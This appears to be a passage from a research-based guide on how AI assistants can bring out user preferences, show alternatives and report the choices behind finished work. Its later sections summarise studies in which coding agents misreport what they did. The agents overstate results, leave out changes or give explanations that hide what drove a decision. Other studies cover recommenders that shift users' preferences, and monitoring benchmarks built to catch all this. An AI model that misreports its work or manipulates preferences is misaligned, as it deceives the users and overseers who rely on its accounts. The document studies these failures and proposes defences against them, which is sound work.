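The method can stop bringing out new preferences if the program shows only the closest matches. A shopper who asks for a cheap laptop with a long battery life may see only laptops that weigh about 3 kilograms, and never think to ask for a lighter one. In *Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions*, Viappiani, Faltings and Pu (2006) therefore also show some options that would probably become the best matches if the user stated one more preference.

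They call an option dominated if another is at least as good on every stated preference and better on at least one. Leaving ties aside, a dominated option *o* gets the score

F(*o*) = 1 − ∏ᵢ (1 − Pᵢ × δᵢ(*o*)),

where the product covers every attribute the user has not mentioned. Pᵢ is the chance that the user cares about attribute *i*. If they do, δᵢ(*o*) is the chance that they would prefer *o* on that attribute to every option that now dominates it. The score estimates how likely it is that a new preference would make *o* worth choosing.

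In this invented example, a traveler has asked only for a low price, and each of the other attributes has a 50% chance of mattering to them. Anyone who cares about stops wants a nonstop flight, anyone who cares about bags wants a bag included, and morning and evening flights are equally popular.

| Flight | Price | Stops | Departure | Checked bag | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $200 | 1 | Morning | No | Already the best match |
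| B | $220 | 1 | Evening | No | 0.25 |
| C | $260 | 0 | Evening | Yes | 0.75 |
| D | $450 | 0 | Morning | Yes | 0 |

Flight C beats both cheaper flights on stops and bags, so δ is 1 for both features. It has no advantage on departure time, because B also leaves in the evening. Its score is 1 − (1 − 0.5)(1 − 0.5)(1 − 0) = 0.75. Flight B differs from A only in departure time, so its score is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Every feature of flight D is also available on at least one cheaper flight, so one new preference could not justify its price. The program should show C next to A.

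Viappiani and colleagues tested the method on a website for student housing. Some users saw the six best matches, while others saw the three best matches and three suggestions. Among the 63 active users, those who saw suggestions added an average of 1.46 preferences to their initial list, compared with 0.64 for those who didn't. Both groups went through about three rounds of searching.

In a second study, 40 students used both versions and then read all 100 listings to find their true favorite. The table shows how often they had already chosen it.

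| Order of versions | After the first search | After the second search |
|---|---|---|
| Without suggestions, then with them | 45% | 80% |
| With suggestions, then without them | 72% | 67% |

The paper's abstract reports an improvement of up to 78%, which is the relative increase from 45% to 80%. The students who reached 80% were on their second search, so they had also had more practice. When only first searches are compared, the difference is still large, at 45% without suggestions and 72% with them. The researchers could not confirm that the extra preferences fully explained the better choices. They suspect suggestions also helped students state more accurate preferences.

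### Telling the user what to look at

An example brings out a preference only if the user notices the relevant feature. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of features: those users can answer a question about, such as price; those they need to see in an example; and those someone must explain to them, such as the difference between two fabrics.

In one study, researchers asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater. For each feature, people could answer, ask for examples or ask for an explanation, and everyone needed help at least once. People stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% after reading an explanation. The researchers counted any written preference, so the study does not show whether these preferences would have lasted.

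In a separate study, Saracay and colleagues tested five models with simulated shoppers. No model led shoppers to the right item more than 56% of the time in any product category. The models showed many examples but often described only the features the shopper had already asked for, and none offered technical explanations unprompted. When the researchers replaced GPT-4.1 mini's descriptions with complete ones, its success rate rose from 36% to 46%.

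Complete descriptions would be too long for most work, so an assistant needs to know which features to point out. *DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) finds them by having a model write 30 versions of the same text. It looks for the main ways the model's internal activity varies between versions, and a second model labels each one, for example "formality" or "urgency". The writer sees a slider for each, with sample text from both ends, and can highlight what changes when they move it.

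All 16 writers who tried the program agreed that the sliders covered things they wanted to adjust, and 15 said they would not have thought to ask for the same changes. Sometimes a slider only named something the writer already wanted, as when someone who wanted "more seriousness" recognized it as formality. The writers said using the sliders took much less effort than writing instructions, but they did not rate their results as more successful.

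This kind of sampling cannot reveal a choice that the model makes the same way every time, such as dropping incomplete rows. To reveal such a choice, the assistant has to change that step deliberately.

### A procedure for comparing two results

An assistant that has identified a discretionary choice could bring it to the user like this:

1. Do the work using its best guess, or do a small part of it if the whole job is slow.
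2. Change one choice and repeat the work, keeping everything else the same.
3. Drop the comparison if nobody likely to use the result would care about the difference.
4. Show the two results side by side and say in a sentence what differs between them.
5. Let the user choose either result, ask for something else or say that they don't mind.

In the survey example, the assistant would show this table.

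| | Keep responses without an age | Drop them |
|---|---|---|
| Northern responses counted | 400 | 300 |
| North's mean | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| South's mean | 7.5 | 7.5 |

Underneath, it could write: "The only difference is 100 Northern customers who gave a score but no age. Here are five of their responses." The responses may matter more than the means. If all five say "test", the user will probably want to drop the rows. If they complain about late deliveries, the user may realize they want to count every unhappy customer.

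Changing one choice at a time lets the user see what caused the difference. If the second version also removed duplicate responses, the user could not tell which change had moved the North's mean. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) uses an economic model to make a similar point about shoppers. People learn what they value when their experiences vary enough, but may not if the same features always appear together.

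This approach can miss choices that matter only in combination. For example, a traveler who wanted both a nonstop flight and a morning departure would choose flight D, which scored zero.

The procedure also works for tasks that the assistant can do only once. For example, the assistant can draft two versions of an email, one apologizing for a delay and one only explaining it, and send neither until the user has chosen. For a long report, two versions of the opening paragraph may be enough to show the user which tone they want.

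### Putting the choices inside the result

Some designers build alternatives into the finished work. *Elicitive User Interfaces* (Kim, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces DITTO, a tool that creates small interactive pages, such as an event planner or a study guide. After generating a page, DITTO looks for decisions the user did not request, such as the order of a list or an assumed weekly budget. It ignores those that the user's request or a clear convention settles, and marks some of the rest. A mark may offer alternatives, flag an assumed value or leave a space for the user to fill.

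The researchers describe six ways in which such marks can vary:

- how finished the page looks around them;
- how noticeable they are;
- how many appear at once;
- how often they return;
- how strongly they ask for a response;
- how closely they are tied to one part of the page.

Twelve people each made three pages with DITTO and acted on 139 of its 330 marks (42%). They said that 63% of the preferences the marks brought up had come from seeing the mark, and that the rest had already been on their minds. They acted on 50% of the more noticeable marks and 37% of the subtler ones. When a mark they had passed over appeared again, they acted on it only 13% to 15% of the time.

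People rated the marks they ignored almost exactly as welcome as the ones they used. Some had looked at the alternatives and preferred what they had. So when a user ignores a mark, an assistant should not assume that they did not want to see the choice.

A polished result can also discourage changes. In an earlier study of ten people, participants said that finished-looking pages did not seem open to change, and one would have preferred to see plain boxes first. An assistant could show the survey user a rough table before adding charts and commentary.

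Kim and colleagues suggest tailoring marks to the person more than to the task. Differences between people accounted for 43% of the variation in how welcome the marks felt, compared with 4% for differences between tasks. However, sorting 36 sessions into 12 groups at random would account for about 31% of the variation on average, so the 43% figure is weak evidence. The study also did not compare marked pages with unmarked ones or measure whether people's changes made the pages more useful.

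### Do displayed options steer people?

When people used DITTO's marks to express a preference, they picked one of the displayed alternatives 79% of the time. The alternatives may have matched what people already wanted, or people may have settled for what they were shown. If they settled, an assistant's choice of which options to show also influences what users end up wanting.

The survey *Digital Nudging with Recommender Systems* (2020), which covers systems that choose products or posts to show people, notes that simply listing options emphasizes some and hides others. A language model can do this without anyone intending it. According to *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026), a model that recommends brands generates its own short list as it answers, with no catalog or shelf plan that an outsider could inspect.

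Some systems have an incentive to change what people want. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) explains that a system trained to maximize engagement can increase it by making users more predictable. The paper argues that preventing this requires knowing what people want their own preferences to be.

A system can satisfy users by changing what they want, so their satisfaction doesn't prove that it served them well. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) compared simulated recommenders trained with and without a penalty for changing users' preferences. A recommender trained without the penalty scored 7.49 when judged by users' final preferences but −0.08 when judged by their initial ones. With the penalty, the scores were 5.28 and 6.21, respectively. The writers who liked their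 sliders could likewise have been reporting preferences they had formed by using them.

Tests with simulated users cannot determine whether an assistant reveals people's preferences or creates them. The simulated shoppers in *ACCORD* have their "new" preferences written into their instructions from the start, so an agent can only reveal them. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), who train models to help people discover what they want, acknowledge the same limitation in *DiscoverLLM*. Their simulated users can discover only things they are already inclined to want, whereas an assistant may have more influence over a real person who starts with no direction.

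Showing people alternatives can steer them, but leaving the alternatives out steers them too. One participant in the ten-person study said of a finished page that "my thinking converged on it". A survey user who sees only 8.0 has less chance to form an independent view than one who sees both 8.0 and 7.0.

Questions can also distort the preferences people state. Viappiani and colleagues describe a student who wants an unfurnished place and doesn't mind which type. Asked to choose between a room, a studio and an apartment, the student may say "apartment" because apartments are usually unfurnished, and so miss the studio that would have suited them best.

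There is also some evidence that choices between options reflect real preferences. In an experiment in *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026), people's choices conveyed their preferences better than prompts they had written, and two choices were as predictive as a prompt. That would be surprising if the choices were mostly arbitrary, although a consistent bias in how people choose could also make their choices predictable.

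A stronger test is whether people stand by a choice after seeing every option. In the housing study, students who started with suggestions were more likely to stand by their choice after reading all 100 listings. Students with suggestions also chose apartments that cost about 7% more. The researchers took this as a sign of satisfaction, but it is weaker evidence because a landlord trying to raise rents would want the same result.

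Steering is most dangerous when whoever selects the options profits from one of them. *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (2022), a field experiment with movie recommendations, found that recommendations influence people largely by informing them, and warns that a platform can use the same influence to push its own or more profitable products. A shopping assistant that earns a commission therefore needs more scrutiny than an assistant that cleans a spreadsheet.

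An assistant can reduce its influence by describing each option in equal detail and varying which comes first. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) used an experiment that offered people only items that fit their stated preferences about equally well, so that no item could be chosen just because its description claimed a better fit. An assistant can take the same precaution. In the survey example, the assistant should also ask why the ages are missing before it shows the means.

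The assistant should also treat the user's choice as provisional. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) found that people sometimes answered questions they had no strong feelings about, and recommends letting them mark a preference as tentative or "not sure". If the survey user chooses to keep the 100 customers, the assistant can use that choice for this report. But the assistant should ask whether the same reasoning applies to other surveys and other missing answers before saving the choice as a standing rule.

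## Reporting the choices behind finished work

Many choices arise only while an assistant is working, so a user may first learn of them from the finished result. Ordinary write-ups leave many of them out. Balaji and colleagues compared written reports with the code behind them and found that the reports revealed about 64% of the decisions in AI agents' analyses and 53% of those in human ones.

Assistants often finish a task with a list of changes. In the survey example, it might read:

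> I corrected misspelled region names, removed 100 incomplete rows, calculated mean satisfaction by region and rounded the results to one decimal place.

This is accurate, and it even mentions the step that matters. But a user who has never thought about missing ages would probably take the removal for routine tidying. A decision report would be more useful:

> The North leads only because I left out 100 Northern customers who gave a score but no age. You hadn't given a rule for this, so I followed the common practice of dropping incomplete rows. I could have kept them, because the means don't use age. The North's mean would then be 7.0 instead of 8.0, and the South would lead with 7.5. I haven't checked why the ages are missing. The rows are in a separate file, and I can restore them in a few seconds. The change log lists smaller choices, such as rounding.

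The list of changes covers only what the assistant did to the data. The decision report adds the alternative, its effect on the result, who made the choice and how to reverse it.

### Why this rather than that

Research on explanation supports naming the alternative. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. It found that people want to know why an event happened instead of some alternative, which philosophers call the foil, and rarely want to hear every cause.

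The right explanation depends on what the person expected to happen instead. Suppose someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if they expected her to leave it closed, but a poor one if they expected her to turn on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain either action. Similarly, "I removed the rows because ages were missing" does not explain why the assistant removed the rows instead of filling in the ages.

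People ask such questions when something surprises them, according to *Contrastive Explanation* (2018). But the survey user who receives 8.0 and 7.5 has no reason to be surprised, so the assistant has to supply the foil. Miller suggests using the normal case as the foil when a question doesn't name one. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) recommends anticipating where the person and the system are likely to disagree. Here, the natural foil is keeping the customers whose ages are missing.

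Extra detail can weaken an explanation. In one experiment that Miller describes, people predicted a student's grades from the number of hours the student studied. Adding irrelevant facts about the student made their predictions less extreme. The effect disappeared when people learned the researchers had chosen the facts at random, which suggests people normally assume a speaker includes only what is relevant. A decision report that gives as much space to rounding as to 100 missing customers could mislead its reader in the same way.

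Miller also distinguishes explanations from justifications, which give reasons why a decision is good but may not describe how it was made. If the assistant dropped the rows out of habit, it should not claim afterward that it judged them unreliable. The user cannot detect a false claim like this from the decision report alone and would have to check the report against the work.

### Lessons from design records

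Designers have long tried to record their decisions and the reasons for them, a practice called design rationale. *Making Argumentation Serve Design* (Fischer, Lemke and colleagues, 1991) credits the design theorist Horst Rittel with first advocating it in 1972. Rittel's records listed issues, each with the answers that designers had selected and rejected.

Many software teams now use architecture decision records, which Michael Nygard introduced in Cognitect's *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011). Each is a short document describing a decision, its context, its status and its consequences. If the team changes the decision, it keeps the record and marks it as superseded.

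*Record Sufficiency* (2026) points out that these formats have no field for the rule or authority that settled a matter, or for how to challenge the decision. A team recording its own choices may not miss those fields. But a user reading about an assistant's choices needs to know whether each one came from their request, a rules file or the assistant's default. They also need a way to change it.

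Some evidence suggests such records are useful. *Applying empirical software engineering to software architecture* (2017) describes an experiment in which the requirements for a system changed. Individuals and teams made better decisions when they had a record of the earlier goals and alternatives.

Even so, people often don't keep these records. The architects in *Software Architecture Decision-Making Practices and Challenges* (2016) saw the value of recording their reasons, but their companies recorded them only in limited areas, and the architects wanted a lighter method. *One Size Fits All?* (Nogueira, Silva and Conte, 2026) compared Nygard's format with a more detailed one in an experiment with 33 students. Nygard's format scored higher overall, but the score rewarded quick writing and gave the least weight to comprehension, so it does not show that shorter records lead to better decisions.

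An assistant can write a record in seconds, so the main concern is how long it takes to read. *Lore* (Stetsenko, 2026) proposes that coding agents attach a short record to every change they save. Its optional fields include rejected alternatives, the agent's confidence, how easily the change can be reversed, and what the agent did not test. Nobody has yet tested the proposal, but the field for what was not tested is useful in any decision report. In the survey, it prompts the assistant to say that it hasn't checked why the ages are missing.

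Architects may not want to delegate all of this, though. Focus group participants in *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (2026) used AI to write decision records but insisted on human judgment for the reasons behind the decisions.

### Aporia: decisions as an editable list

Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia*, make the list of decisions the center of the work. Their tool, Aporia, works like this:

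1. The programmer enters a goal, and an agent responds with yes-or-no questions about the design, five at a time. Each comes with arguments for both answers and links to relevant code.
2. The programmer's answers go into a list called the Decision Bank. The programmer can edit or withdraw them, or add decisions that the agent never asked about.
3. A second agent writes a set of tests for each decision.
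4. A third agent writes the code and runs the tests.

In the researchers' example, a programmer is building a website for reviewing conference papers. Aporia asks whether to hide reviewers' names from authors. The question reminds the programmer that they also want to hide authors' names from reviewers, which they had not mentioned.

The researchers tested Aporia with 14 programmers. Each spent 25 minutes on one task with Aporia and 25 minutes on another with Claude Code, both running Claude Sonnet 4.6. One task was to control who could see a paper's details, and the other was to suggest eligible reviewers. Afterward, without looking at the code, the programmers described the rules their program followed, and the researchers compared these descriptions with what the code did.

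| | Aporia | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Rules described, on average | 10.9 | 10.4 |
| Described rules that the code contradicted | 4.7% | 12.1% |
| Rules in the code that the participant did not mention, on average | 1.7 | 2.6 |

Participants therefore understood their programs better with Aporia. In the paper's statistical model, which adjusts for the task and the order of the tools, contradictions were 79% less likely with Aporia. The averages in the table differ by 61%.

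The last row matters most for decision reports because it includes choices the agent may have made without the programmer noticing. For example, one participant's code listed reviewers alphabetically, which the participant never mentioned. The difference in that row was not statistically significant.

Participants made about three times as many decisions with Aporia, and nine said it raised points they had not considered. They did not find it significantly more demanding. They rated the Decision Bank 4.4 out of 5 for usefulness and the tests 3.3, and 11 of the 14 did not always look at the tests. Kasibatla and colleagues think people preferred the Decision Bank because they could skim it.

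The study cannot show how much the list contributed, because Aporia also asked questions and wrote tests. The Decision Bank contains only what the programmer decided, not what the agent chose while writing the code. An agent could add those choices to the same list and mark them as its own.

### Do people catch mistakes when they see the assumptions?

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* tested whether better summaries help people check an agent that browses the web. It describes three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

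In the first, participants used the agent's ordinary log of actions and screenshots. One task was to compare the cost of annual aquarium passes and daily tickets for a family. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent did not find the youth price and estimated it, which only three of the participants noticed.

The second study compared three kinds of summary:

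- **Flowchart:** a diagram of the agent's main steps.
- **Citation:** a short written justification linked to screenshots.
- **Specification:** a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy, followed by the assumptions the agent had made.

| Summary | Wrong answers that participants identified | All answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 57% | 391 seconds |
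| Citation | 52% | 63% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 77% | 525 seconds |

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. This may explain why the flowchart, which emphasized the process, did worst. But each summary came with different tasks, which may account for some of the difference.

In the third study, the researchers added requirements and assumptions to the ordinary log and linked each one to the relevant steps. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary log.

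| | Ordinary log | With requirements and assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Average time | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when participants identified a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Average confidence when participants accepted a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new interface made people faster and more confident but hardly more accurate. Their confidence rose most when they were wrong. The study had only 12 participants, so these estimates are very uncertain, and the assumptions may not have caused the misplaced confidence. The researchers suspect it came from the green check marks beside the requirements, which appeared whenever the agent logged success, even if it had not succeeded.

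Three participants disagreed with the listed assumptions and would have changed them for their own use. Three wanted to edit the requirements or assumptions and have the agent act on the changes. Two worried that something was missing when the list was short or empty. The researchers wrote the lists by hand from the agent's logs, so lists that an agent wrote itself might have more gaps.

The study is a limited guide to decision reports because every task had one correct answer. Participants were looking for errors, but a decision report also has to help people notice choices they would have made differently. Several participants expected the assumptions to be more useful in everyday work than in the study.

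### How practitioners review agents' work

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. They recruited participants through professional contacts and social media. The answers are self-reported and may differ from what participants actually do.

Of the 115 respondents, 74% said they manually reviewed an agent's changes, 67% checked its reasoning or logs, and 39% used another tool or agent to check the work. But 42% of 107 respondents sometimes cut short or skipped their review of the reasoning because of lack of time, fatigue or too much information. Still, 58% wanted a lasting record of what the agent had done. A short decision report backed by a full log would allow a quick review and preserve that record.

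Answers to the permission questions show which actions people consider risky. Almost everyone (98%) was more willing to let an agent read files without changing them. In contrast, 69% were less willing to let an agent delete files, and 23% would never allow it. Interviewees also considered whether they could undo an action. Salerno and colleagues recommend including this information in the permission request, and a decision report should include it for the same reason.

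People do not always read permission requests before approving them. Only 48% of respondents said they read them carefully, while 34% skimmed them and 21% approved them by default. A third had become less careful over time. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a preference. An assistant that saved these approvals as standing rules could follow rules the user never meant to make.

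Permission to act also leaves many choices open. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but the agent changed others too. In the survey example, a user who lets the assistant edit the spreadsheet has not agreed to exclude 100 customers. A decision report should therefore include important choices even when the user approved the actions that carried them out.

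### How long the report should be

As with stated assumptions, a choice is worth reporting if the harm this is likely to prevent outweighs the effort of reading about it. By that standard, the missing ages are worth reporting, while the column widths belong in the log.

Each added item can also make the others easier to miss. In the earlier example, a job involved 40 choices, only three of which mattered to the user. If the report lists all 40 and the user has a 20% chance of noticing each one, they will notice 0.6 of the important three on average. If it lists only eight, including two of the important three, and the user has a 70% chance of noticing each one, they will notice 1.4 on average. These figures are invented, but they show how a shorter report can be better even if the assistant selects the items imperfectly.

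None of these studies establishes the best number of items to include in a report. Early users of Aporia felt overwhelmed when they saw too many questions at once, and the researchers settled on five. Five items is a reasonable starting point for a report on a routine task, although answering a question takes more effort than reading an item. For a larger decision, *Architecture Decision Record*, a guide for software teams, recommends keeping the record to about a page.

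An assistant's own confidence is a poor way to select items, because it may be certain about a habit that it has never questioned. It is safer to include a choice if any of these is true:

- The alternative would change a conclusion or a figure the user is likely to rely on.
- The choice would be difficult or expensive to reverse.
- The assistant did something that went beyond the request.
- The assistant had to choose between conflicting instructions.

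The first condition requires the assistant to try the alternative, or at least estimate its effect.

### Order and timing

arc42, a documentation guide for software teams, suggests ordering decisions by importance and consequences. An assistant should usually put urgent items first, such as an email it has already sent or a deletion that the user can reverse only until midnight. Next come choices that affect the main result. Listing choices in the order the assistant made them could bury the missing ages among minor corrections to the data.

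The assistant should record each choice when it makes it, but wait until the end to decide which ones to report, because it may not know earlier which ones affect the result. For example, when it drops incomplete rows from a comparison of regions, it doesn't yet know that this will put the North ahead. If it waits until the end to record its choices, it may have to reconstruct its reasons. Human designers also have to work out some reasons afterward because they make some decisions without conscious thought, according to *Making Argumentation Serve Design* (1996).

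If the user cannot reverse a choice, the assistant should raise it before acting, because reporting it at the end is too late. If the user is watching, some choices may also be worth showing during the work. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69% of respondents said they sometimes interrupted or redirected an agent while it worked, and 52% said they checked the result at the end.

If the user forwards only the table to a manager, the manager won't see a decision report in the chat. The assistant should therefore also put a short note under the table, such as "The North's mean excludes 100 customers who did not give their age."

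### When users accept a choice because they were told about it

A short, well-placed decision report can still give false reassurance. One participant in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* accepted an answer partly because "the assumptions make sense to me as well". An Aporia user admitted to "just kind of clicking yes" on some questions. People may assume a choice was sound because the assistant disclosed it.

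Naming the alternative and its effect should help, because it gives the user something to disagree with. "I excluded incomplete responses" sounds responsible, so the user may not question it. Adding "the South leads if I include them" shows the user that there is a decision to make. The assistant should also avoid check marks and words such as "verified" unless it has checked something, and it should say what it left unchecked. These precautions are plausible, but none of the studies tested them separately.

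For the one or two choices that matter most, the assistant can ask for an explicit answer before anyone uses the result. In the survey, it could label the table a draft until the user chooses whether to include the 100 customers. If the user doesn't reply, the assistant should not assume approval or apply the same choice to the next survey.

Miller notes that the person giving an explanation may want to build trust, while the person receiving it wants to understand. A report can make users more confident without helping them catch more unwanted choices. How often users change the choices they would object to and leave the others alone is therefore a better measure of success than their confidence.

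## Checking the report against the work

Someone has to compare a decision report with the work to find choices the report leaves out. Most of the research on how well the two match concerns coding agents, which leave a detailed record of what they did.

### How often descriptions and code disagree

A coding agent often submits its finished work as a pull request, a proposed change to a project with a description for the people who review it. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, scored how well the description matched the code in 23,247 pull requests from five agents. Their score, from 0 to 1, combines three signals:

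- whether the kinds of files that the description mentions actually changed (40% of the score);
- whether the length of the description suits the size of the change (30%);
- whether its language suits the type of task (30%).

For example, a description that mentions new tests loses points if no test file changed. The researchers counted any score below 0.61 as a mismatch and found mismatches in 1.7% of pull requests. The rate ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot.

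Of 432 pull requests with partial or clear mismatches, sorted by hand, 45% had descriptions that claimed changes the agent had not made. Another 22% left out significant changes, which is the bigger concern for a decision report, and 19% contained placeholder text.

Projects accepted 28% of the mismatched pull requests and 80% of the others. The accepted mismatched pull requests took an average of 55.8 hours to merge, compared with 16.0 hours for the others. Both differences persisted when the researchers adjusted for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change, but they do not show that bad descriptions caused the rejections. Copilot produced 234 of the 406 mismatches, and projects accepted 3.4% of those. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to look for empty changes and phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it", so some of these pull requests may have been unfinished.

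The 1.7% figure is rough, because in a human-labeled sample the score caught only 55% of the clear mismatches, and about a quarter of the cases it flagged were false alarms. The score also cannot detect a choice made inside a file, such as whether a script drops or keeps incomplete rows, because both versions are the same type of file and nearly the same length.

Checking individual claims turns up far more problems. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from real coding sessions with the record of the agent's work. In 37% of the reports, at least one claim contradicted the record or went beyond what it supported.

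The researchers separately studied 339 such claims that agents had admitted to after a user challenged them. Of these, 69% overstated what the work had achieved. One agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had sent its changes to the wrong repository. Dealing with such a problem took an average of 4.3 more user turns and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time, although half the cases took under six minutes.

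### Why some studies find close agreement

Other studies report that agents describe their work well, largely because those studies use looser measures. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) used a language model to measure how similar pull request descriptions were to the code in meaning. Out of a maximum of 1, the average was 0.94 for agents' pull requests and 0.93 for people's. When similarity was measured by shared words, the averages were only 0.12 and 0.10.

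Similarity of meaning shows only that a description and a change are about the same subject. A description of the survey script could omit the deleted rows and still score highly, since both would be about cleaning data and calculating means. The study also did not test how far the score drops when a description is paired with the wrong code, and it included only accepted pull requests.

In *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026), agents described individual commits better than people did but were slightly worse at summarizing whole pull requests (0.86 against 0.88). The pull request scores came from comparing each summary with the commit messages, not with the code, so an agent could leave a choice out of both without lowering its score.

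Even an accurate report leaves out most of what happened. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) found that final reports mentioned about 9% of the agent's actions across 5,115 coding sessions. Much of this omission is sensible, because a typical session had 59 actions and few readers need to know about every file the agent opened.

A second, more worrying result is that the further agents departed from their stated plan, the more their reports resembled the plan rather than what they did (a rank correlation of 0.55). When agents followed the plan, their reports matched their actions. The measure is coarse, since it sorts all actions into six types and the typical report contained only four claims. But if the pattern holds, reports are least reliable about choices that come up midway, such as what to do about missing ages.

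### Information that agents did not pass on

An agent may also fail to mention information that the user needs for a decision. *Thinking Is Not Telling* (Li, Oh and colleagues, 2026) studied this in simulated customer service, where the agent can see policies and order records that the customer cannot.

In one case, a customer wanted to cancel a garden hose from an order containing other items, but the system could cancel only whole orders. One agent explained this, and the customer decided to keep the order. Another agent, which had to write private notes before each step, asked only why the customer wanted to cancel, and the customer confirmed the cancellation.

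The researchers distinguish five kinds of information an agent might fail to disclose:

- **State correction:** the order has already arrived, so the customer cannot cancel it.
- **Option:** these replacements are available.
- **Constraint:** the system can cancel only the whole order.
- **Consequence:** the refund will take five to seven days.
- **Proactive retrieval:** these are the customer's other orders, which they did not ask about.

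To test whether the missing information mattered, the researchers matched 214 failed conversations with successful ones about the same task. They went back to the customer's last decision before the agent first changed anything, rewrote the agent's message, and continued the conversation from there.

| What the researchers added to the message | First action corrected | Task eventually succeeded |
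|---|---|---|
| Extra words only | 6.1% | 19.0% |
| The failed agent's private notes | 6.5% | 15.4% |
| Missing information from a successful conversation | 11.7% | 20.3% |

Supplying the missing information nearly doubled the share of first actions the agent got right but hardly changed the final success rate, because conversations could still go wrong later. Adding the failed agents' own notes helped no more than adding extra words. This suggests that the agents often did not recognize what the customer needed to know, so publishing their notes would not have been enough.

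Constraints and state corrections were missing most often. Li and colleagues told agents to disclose such information before asking for a decision. Among agents that also took private notes, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 52% to 58% and DeepSeek-V3.1's from 59% to 63%. Agents without the notes gained less, and both models are old. For the survey, the equivalent instruction would be to tell the user about anything in the data that limits or changes the answer.

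### Do explanations match what drove the decision?

A report may include a choice but give the wrong reason for it. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what drove the model's answer. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tests faithfulness by measuring whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. If a model says it predicted heart disease because of a patient's age, the observer should be better able to guess its answer for a younger patient.

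Their measure is the share of possible improvement that the explanation provides:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an observer's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%, the score would be 0.05 / 0.20 = 25%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, with other models as the observers, scores ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped observers more than those that other models wrote for the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. Asking the assistant for its reasons is therefore worthwhile, even if a reviewer will check the work.

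However, between 5% and 15% of explanations led every observer to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue toward four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it preferred not to intervene. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

Explanations can also omit a factor that affected the decision. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) changed one detail at a time in applications for jobs, loans and university places. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when an otherwise identical application mentioned a minority religion. When this detail changed the decision, the model's reasoning cited religion only 12% of the time.

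Researchers disagree about whether better models will solve this. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) associates each doubling of model size with a 12-point rise in faithfulness, but Mayne and colleagues found no clear trend among commercial models. They also cite a 2025 study by Siegel and colleagues that found improvement with size, and two others with mixed or negative results. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that explanations help both people and models, but the benefit depends on which similar cases the researchers use in the test.

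A user can apply the same idea to a decision report. Suppose the assistant says it dropped 100 customers because incomplete responses are unreliable. The user could give it a copy of the file in which those customers have an age but lack a postcode. If the assistant then keeps them, its stated reason was at best incomplete.

### Using a second model as a reviewer

A second model can compare a report with the record of the work, but how many unfaithful claims it catches depends heavily on how the user asks. Yang and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to find any in a set of reports, and it caught 60% of the unfaithful claims. When they gave it a structured procedure based on the kinds of false claim they had identified, it caught 87% and raised fewer false alarms.

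Finding a choice that nobody reported is harder than checking a written claim, as that reviewer did. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark to measure this, AgentMonBench, which has three parts of 100 software examples each.

SpecGAP starts with finished programs, each with a detailed document describing what it should do. It deletes 484 rules from the documents, usually four or five from each, and leaves the programs unchanged. The reviewer has to find behavior that the document no longer specifies. One deleted rule covered how to score unanswered questions, and scoring them differently could reverse a ranking.

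SilentSwap leaves the document alone and changes the program in five places, for a total of 500 changes. One change, in a scoring program, replaced exact matching with similarity of meaning. The program's existing tests still pass after every change, but for each change the researchers wrote another test that passes before it and fails after it.

FeedbackTrace uses real coding sessions in which a user objected to something the agent had done. The reviewer sees the session up to the objection and has to identify the decision that prompted it. In one session, the agent's cleanup risked deleting data that the user wanted to keep.

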